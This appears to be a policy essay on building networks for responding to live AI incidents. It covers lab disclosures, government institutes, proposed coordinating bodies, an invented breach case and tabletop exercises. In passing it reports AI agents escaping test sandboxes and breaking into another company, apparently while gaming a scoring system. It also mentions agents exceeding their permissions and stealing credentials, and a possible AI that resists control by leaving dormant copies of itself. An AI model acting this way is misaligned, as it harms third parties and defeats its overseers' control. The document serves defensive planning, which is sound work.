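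The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December says the labs told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels. On 2 December eight companies publicly backed the US government's call to move to post-quantum methods faster: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Nobody has said how much the six that did not make the discoveries know about them.

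The labs say they made their discoveries "separately", but they are withholding both the dates and the methods, so outsiders can't check this claim. They haven't said whether they found the same weakness, or whether they first learned of each other's work directly or from officials. Dated hashes, like those in Project Glasswing, would let each lab prove later that it had its result before a certain day, but not that the two labs had never talked.

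Besides acting as a go-between, the government tried to slow AI development. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's private effort to "a secret regulatory regime". In their statement, the labs argue against slowing down, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Companies that report a danger to an agency that wants to slow them down may hesitate to report the next one.

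### What the announcement gave away

Anyone looking for the weaknesses now knows that they exist and that an AI model can find them. The remedy, post-quantum standards, is a clue to where they are. These standards replace the methods strangers use to agree on a secret key or check a digital signature, but not the ciphers that then scramble the message, so the weaknesses are probably in the methods being replaced. The *Financial Times* reported, according to Bloomingbit, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, one of those methods. That rules out one of the worst possibilities, since online finance uses RSA-2048.

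The NSA and its partner agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. A codebreaker might search that list for hints but may find none, because the government had not approved those methods for its own use anyway.

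In 2008 Halvar Flake took 13 days to work out most of Kaminsky's flaw from public information. This secret may be harder to guess, but others can also find it independently. Suppose four other groups have good enough models, and each has a 2 per cent chance a month of finding the weakness. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38 per cent. Over four years it is 98 per cent. If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, the six-month figure is 92 per cent. These rates are guesses, but two labs found the weakness within a few months, so the true rate is unlikely to be tiny. The secret can last until Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own move to post-quantum methods, now planned for the first half of 2027. It probably won't last until the end of 2030, the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems.

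Withholding the method was sensible, but the announcement went badly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" in which people filled the gaps with rumours that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin plunged, and by Saturday a US official was telling Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that people didn't need to hoard food. When both labs signed a public statement on Wednesday, they could have said that the new standards were safe and that Monday's paper was a different matter. They said both on Saturday without revealing their methods.

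### Institutes and governments

The American and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. The British one is the AI Security Institute. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

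The most useful case for incident responders came in 2025, when CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. CAISI knew whom to tell, and OpenAI controlled the affected system, as NSP-SEC requires of its members. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let the US government review models before release.

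Britain's institute also passes on warnings. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* drew on those tests to warn other organisations. Such warnings help defenders know what kind of attack to prepare for. Neither institute can order a company to stop a model, and both depend on the companies for access.

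Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. As the new name suggests, members run the same tests in several languages and compare the results, so that each can interpret the others' findings. They could use their contacts in an emergency, but the network has no public procedure for one.

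An AI-ISAC would be closer to what responders need. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to lead one, with help from CAISI and the national cyber director, to spread warnings about AI security across critical industries. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommended that the department set it up so that AI developers and national security agencies could exchange intelligence. It is unclear whether it has opened. In June 2026, Meserole urged Congress to build on existing channels because he said that would be faster than creating new ones. He has an interest in this recommendation because he runs one of those channels, but his point about speed is sound.

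Other plans cover standards and audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Accord's signatories have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor might notice that a company ignores its own alerts, but probably not at the time.

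None of the arrangements now working was built for live incidents. The planned US-China channel is meant for them, and the AI-ISAC could be.

| Arrangement | Members | Content | Speed | Power to act | Built for live incidents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | Weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Continuous, but delays are unpublished | Each company over its own systems | No, though it helps with planning |
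| OpenAI-Anthropic tests | Two companies | Results of safety tests | Months | Each company over its own models | No |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and more than 50 organisations | Use of a model, and lessons from it | As fast as owners can repair flaws | Partners over their own software | No, it aims to prevent them |
| Cryptography disclosures | Two labs, US agencies and the NCSC | Secret weaknesses | Unknown before 2 December | Agencies advise, and system owners make the change | Improvised for one case |
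| US and UK institutes' work with labs | Each institute and the labs that agree | Early access to models, and flaws found | Mostly weeks, with one repair in a day | The labs only | No, but the contacts could help |
| International network of institutes | Ten governments | Test methods and results | Months | None over companies | No |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Safety commitments and audits | Deadlines in December and January | Voluntary | No |
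| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety standards | Not yet running | Undecided | No |
| AI-ISAC (planned in 2025) | Homeland Security, AI developers and critical industries | Warnings about AI security | Unknown | Probably none over companies | Possibly |

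## What a network for AI incidents would need

AI companies could model much of a network for live incidents on the closed groups that computer-security staff already run, including their practice of vouching for new members. But AI incidents differ from ordinary break-ins in ways that affect whom responders have to call and how fast.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, much of the evidence is at another company, which runs the model and records its reasoning, whereas most of the evidence of an ordinary break-in is on the victim's machines. Hugging Face and OpenAI lost a week to this split in July 2026. The transcript of the agent's reasoning would help the victim most, but it may also reveal how the developer trains and tests models, which gives the developer a commercial reason to withhold it.

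AI incidents often have no attacker to catch. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The sample comes from press reports and predates today's agents, so the share may have changed. Still, the company whose AI causes the next intrusion may well want to help the victim.

Programmers can usually repair a software flaw by changing some code, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Retraining is slow and may not work. Brennen says that even finding the cause can take weeks, so every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists stopgaps for developers, such as cutting off access to the model, returning to an earlier version or restricting what its agents can do.

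Agents also act faster than people can consult each other. In July, they were sharing stolen credentials within half an hour of the first leak. An agent that controls a company's server might read the responders' chat, delete log entries or send messages in an engineer's name. AI can also imitate voices, so recognising a colleague's voice on the phone is weaker evidence of who is speaking than it used to be.

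### Contacts, members and lines

Every member of the network needs a named person on call at all hours, and a deputy. Suppose a warning has to pass through three organisations, and each contact answers promptly 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure). The warning then gets through promptly 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). With an equally reliable deputy at each organisation, somebody answers promptly 96 per cent of the time, and the warning gets through promptly 88 per cent of the time (0.96³). If each person is on call one week in four, a company needs eight people to fill both roles, all of whom know its systems well enough to act. It would have to pay them for this, because volunteers can't keep working nights and weekends for years, though many did so for months against Conficker.

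Membership has to extend beyond the largest American labs. According to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot AI all went beyond what their security tests allowed, in cases that came to light within a three-week period. Anthropic and Meta had misconfigured their tests, and Moonshot had given its model too many permissions. The network would also need cloud providers, software suppliers and likely victims. Because a bigger group leaks more, the network could have a small core that discusses details and a much larger directory of people who can act for their companies, like the one INOC-DBA provides for network operators.

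Members of the network need an out-of-band channel, a printed directory and a phrase that each pair of contacts has agreed on in person. Someone who gets an urgent call can call back on the printed number and ask for the phrase. This adds a few minutes to each call, and somebody has to keep the directory current. The check protects against a forged voice, but AI agents could still fool an honest caller with false records, so the recipient should also check the facts.

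### When to call and what to say

An engineer who finds something odd at 3 a.m. has to decide whether to wake a stranger. Let *C* be the harm done by a false alarm, *L* the loss that an early warning would prevent, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Calling makes sense when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If a false alarm wastes 10 hours of other people's time and a timely warning saves 1,000 hours of repairs (these figures are also invented), the engineer should call whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 per cent. But 99 of every 100 calls made at that threshold would be false alarms, and people would stop answering. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each call separately.

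The members would do better to agree on facts that an engineer can recognise. These might include an agent holding another company's credentials or running commands on another company's machine. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident more widely, as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. OpenAI's agents probably caused such an incident in May 2026, when they got onto the internet without permission. This definition is a good test for when to alert a lab's own leaders, but a lab that rang its rivals about every such incident would soon tire them out.

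IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, but they did damage outside the test. A network that used the scale should therefore judge an incident by where its effects occur, not by where the model is running.

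The first message can be short:

- what the caller saw, and when
- what the caller has already stopped
- which server names, accounts or keys to check
- what the recipient should do now
- what the caller doesn't know, and when they will ring again

Some of these messages will be wrong. The caller will have to correct them, and the mistakes may later turn up in a lawsuit. Waiting for a complete account would avoid these mistakes but could take the weeks that Brennen describes.

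Responders also have to protect the evidence. Before anyone cleans or restarts a machine, they should copy its records to storage that the AI system can't reach, although this takes time and the intrusion may still be going on. They can then read a hash of the copy over the phone to a contact at another company, so they can later prove that nobody has altered the records since the call. An agent could still have altered them before then. If transcripts are too sensitive to send, a company could let outsiders read them in its offices, as OpenAI did after the July breach. Gekker and colleagues point out that any system for sharing such material becomes a target itself.

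### Tools, authority and officials

The network should clear its responders to use AI tools before an incident, so that a model's safeguards don't block them as they blocked Hugging Face. Each AI company would keep a list of accounts that may submit real attack data. A criminal could steal one of these accounts, so the companies would need to monitor their use. Responders should also have a second model from a different developer, preferably one they can run themselves. Otherwise they might have to ask a model to investigate its own break-in, as METR's researchers did.

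Somebody must have the authority to stop a system without first holding a meeting. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Circuit-breakers are automatic stops that are installed beforehand and can be reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Escalation is a planned series of stronger measures, up to shutting down networks or power supplies, and needs high-level authorisation. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, and escalation for AI systems that intentionally undermine human control.

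Engineers may not be able to tell these two cases apart in the first hour. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mostly to have been trying to fool a scoring system. It seems safer to use a circuit-breaker in both cases and escalate if the agents keep going. Assuming two false alarms a month that each stop a test run for six hours, the lab would lose 12 of about 720 hours, or less than 2 per cent. But stopping a model that hospitals use could hurt people, so an on-call engineer shouldn't make that decision alone. Gruetzemacher warns against relaxing containment before the threat is gone, since an AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines.

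A network also needs a route to governments. In the United States, it isn't obvious whom to call. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote the October guidance together, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA is missing from the White House's task force on AI. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. The network should agree on one office that is staffed at all hours, and on who calls it. Once the government knows about an incident, the company loses some control over the information, and an investigation may follow.

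Finally, members need regular exercises, because contacts change jobs and calls on a working line can go unanswered, as they have on the hotline between Washington and Beijing. Exercises take up the busiest engineers' time and produce a written list of everything that went wrong.

### Who would run it

Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of this. They differ most on who coordinates.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the labs' safety policies specify when each lab will stop, but not what anyone will do once prevention has failed. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps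 and conflicts between the plans. The proposal draws partly on experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Knowing each other's plans should reduce that uncertainty.

For Gekker and colleagues' agenda, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, and response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues favour a permanent body, such as an AI-ISAC, with membership fees, rules for handling secrets and a regular link to government.

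Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In the first layer of this system, labs and outside researchers send reports to a government clearinghouse, which passes them to working groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. The clearinghouse could notice that the same jailbreak had worked at two labs, which neither lab could see alone. The second layer decides how strict a lab's safeguards must be, partly by estimating how much damage each model could do:

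ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR, or Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies the computing power used to train a model (*C*) by its autonomy (*A*) and its reach into other systems (*R*), with *A* and *R* each between 0 and 1. A model with *C* = 100 and *A* = 0.9 scores 0.9 in a sandbox where *R* = 0.01. If it gets out and *R* is really 0.3, it should have scored 27, thirty times as much. OpenAI's agents were also in a sandbox. Mehta sets a minimum *R* for the most capable models for this reason, but someone still has to guess how high that minimum should be.

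A rough plan covers the first 72 hours after a lab finds a model behaving alarmingly. The lab preserves the logs, pauses access to the model and writes a report that separates what people saw from what they infer. An independent evaluator tests that account, and officials decide on any measure that would burden the public. By the third day, someone tells the public at least that an investigation is under way and when to expect more.

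| Proposal | Who coordinates | Who joins | What is compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry (Mengesha) | A public authority, with an independent panel choosing the scenarios | Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators, agencies | Possibly nothing at first, but members that ignore their own plans could forfeit a bond |
| Security agenda (Gekker and colleagues) | An AI-ISAC or similar body | Labs, major users of AI, government | Fees, and perhaps reports in return for benefits |
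| Two-layer system (Mehta) | A government clearinghouse | Labs, outside researchers, independent working groups | Nothing in the pilot, then reporting and safeguards by law |
| First-72-hours plan | The lab, then an evaluator and officials | Those three and public oversight bodies | Reporting thresholds and roles, fixed beforehand |

Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. A collection of everyone's emergency plans would also be extremely useful to an attacker, including an AI system that got hold of it. And because the registry would list plans but not telephone numbers, it wouldn't help an engineer find the right person at night.

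Some of the people behind the security agenda work for Irregular and Watertight AI, which sell services that the agenda's recommendations could bring more demand for. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. This conflict of interest matters more for the agenda's advice on audits and red-teaming than for its advice on an ISAC. A better objection to the ISAC is that security staff in Mathew and Cheshire's survey rated such bodies well below trusted peers.

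Mehta's system depends most on government. The clearinghouse in the American version would combine CAISI with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, but Mehta acknowledges that neither has the legal mandate. Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail, including officials using safety reports to spy on labs or punish those out of favour. Labs might also learn to lower their scores without lowering the risk. The comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, and a central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but no equivalent rescue exists once a dangerous model has spread.

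The 72-hour plan sensibly separates the people who diagnose the problem from those who decide what the public should bear. But agents can do most of their damage before an evaluator logs in, so the plan would need someone at the lab with the power to act alone in the first hour.

The AI-ISAC seems the best place for the directory and the duty roster, since it needs neither a new regulator nor an agreed measure of risk. It could also run Mengesha's simplest version of the registry, which requires only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Even with both, the network would still need contacts who already know each other.

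### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose an American lab discovers at 3 a.m. on a Saturday that agents in one of its tests have stored login keys belonging to three other companies. The three are an American web host that belongs to the network, an American software firm that doesn't, and a German company that makes hospital equipment. All the times below are assumptions.

| Assumed time after discovery | Who acts | What they say | What they withhold |
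| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | The lab's on-call engineer stops the test and copies the logs | Nothing yet | |
| 30 minutes | The engineer rings the web host's contact | Which keys to cancel, which server names to look for, and that the test has stopped | The full keys, the agents' transcripts and the other victims' names |
| 45 minutes | The engineer rings the software firm's public security number | The same, and how to check the caller's identity | The same |
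| 1½ hours | The engineer rings Germany's national response team, which rings the German company | The same, with the German team confirming that the warning is genuine | The same |
| 3 hours | The web host rings back | The agents rented a machine that is still running | Data about other customers |
| 3½ hours | The lab warns the other AI companies, marking the message TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The server names and how the agents got out | The victims' names |
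| 5 hours | The lab rings its government contact | A summary, including the foreign victim | Transcripts, until both sides agree how to handle them |
| 24 hours | The lab sends everyone a written account | Corrections and open questions | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack |

The engineer identifies each key by its account name and last four characters, since sending the whole key would create another copy to steal. Nobody at the lab tests whether a key still works, because that would mean entering another company's system without permission, and the victims can check for themselves.

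The web host can shut down the rented machine under its own terms of service. If the agents had moved to a host that refused to help, the lab would need police or a court.

Four hours in (also an assumption), the German company finds that the agents have entered a server that hospitals use to monitor patients' equipment. The lab's American engineer wants the server taken offline at once. The company fears that disconnecting it would endanger patients. The engineer can describe what the agents were trying to do, but has no right to make this decision and knows nothing about the wards. The network must hand the decision over to the company, the hospitals and the German authorities, and the engineer should stay on the line to answer questions.

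The American government also has to tell the German government that this was an accident, because an engineer can't speak for the United States. This should be easy with Germany. If the victim were a Chinese company, the lab might have no contact who could confirm the warning, and the American government would have to send its message through a channel that neither it nor the Chinese government has said is open. The lab should still try to warn the company directly, after checking that sanctions allow it.

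The value of the network in this case depends on how long the agents had held the keys before the lab noticed at 3 a.m. If they had held them for 72 hours, the German company hears of the danger after 73½ hours. If the lab would have needed a week to find the right people without the network, the company would have heard after 240 hours, so the network cuts the exposure by 69 per cent. Making the calls twice as fast would save only another 45 minutes, whereas detecting the agents twice as fast would save 36 hours. Once a network works, the lab therefore gains more from better monitoring than from faster calls.

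### What exercises have tested

In June 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held the US government's first exercise on an AI security incident, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA kept the scenario secret, as is usual for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis. SecurityWeek says the exercise examined how government, companies and foreign partners would share information. CISA used the lessons for the playbook it published in 2025, and planned a second exercise to test the playbook.

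*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They wanted faster analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written beforehand. Many thought agents that had spread as far as those in the scenario might be almost impossible to stop.

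*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the state had helped fund, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

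The officials had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its model, and negotiations with other countries were too slow. They also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings. The officials were playing roles, and the organisers designed the scenario to raise such issues. Still, both sets of exercises point to a need for additional sources of information. An engineer who recognised a server name could have told the American players whose agents they were facing, and a second source could have spared the Europeans from relying on the developer.

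Other exercises have focused on defence against AI-assisted attacks. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise, set in 2027, in which executives from 14 technology companies and staff of US Cyber Command faced attacks that adapted arguably faster than human defenders could respond. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the think tank CSIS ran for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A simulation in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* was closer to the problem of a first call, because players representing US agencies had to respond to ambiguous signs that a lab had lost control of an AI system.

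AI companies also rehearse privately. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, mainly so that they can quickly educate members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises for a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Briefing politicians is reasonable preparation, but it would not help with operational tasks such as getting a stolen key cancelled.

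Cross-border exercises seem to be rarer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries and found clear gaps in joint exercises and in exchanging information about risks. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed any secret exercises.

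None of these exercises is publicly known to have tested whether one lab's on-call engineer can reach another's at night. This would be easy to test by ringing each contact once a month, at a random hour, and asking them to cancel a dummy key. Even if one contact answered all 12 calls in a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 20 similar members answered all 240 calls, that upper limit would fall to about 1 per cent. Mehta suggests measuring how long responders take to assess a report, how long an intruder stays inside, how many organisations apply the fix and how good the disclosure is.

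A harder test would use real attackers. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure, and showed that the defences were inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund similar exercises at AI companies. By the third year, these could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or whose systems count as critical infrastructure. The organisers would need a reliable way to stop such an exercise, since the breach of Hugging Face also began as a test.
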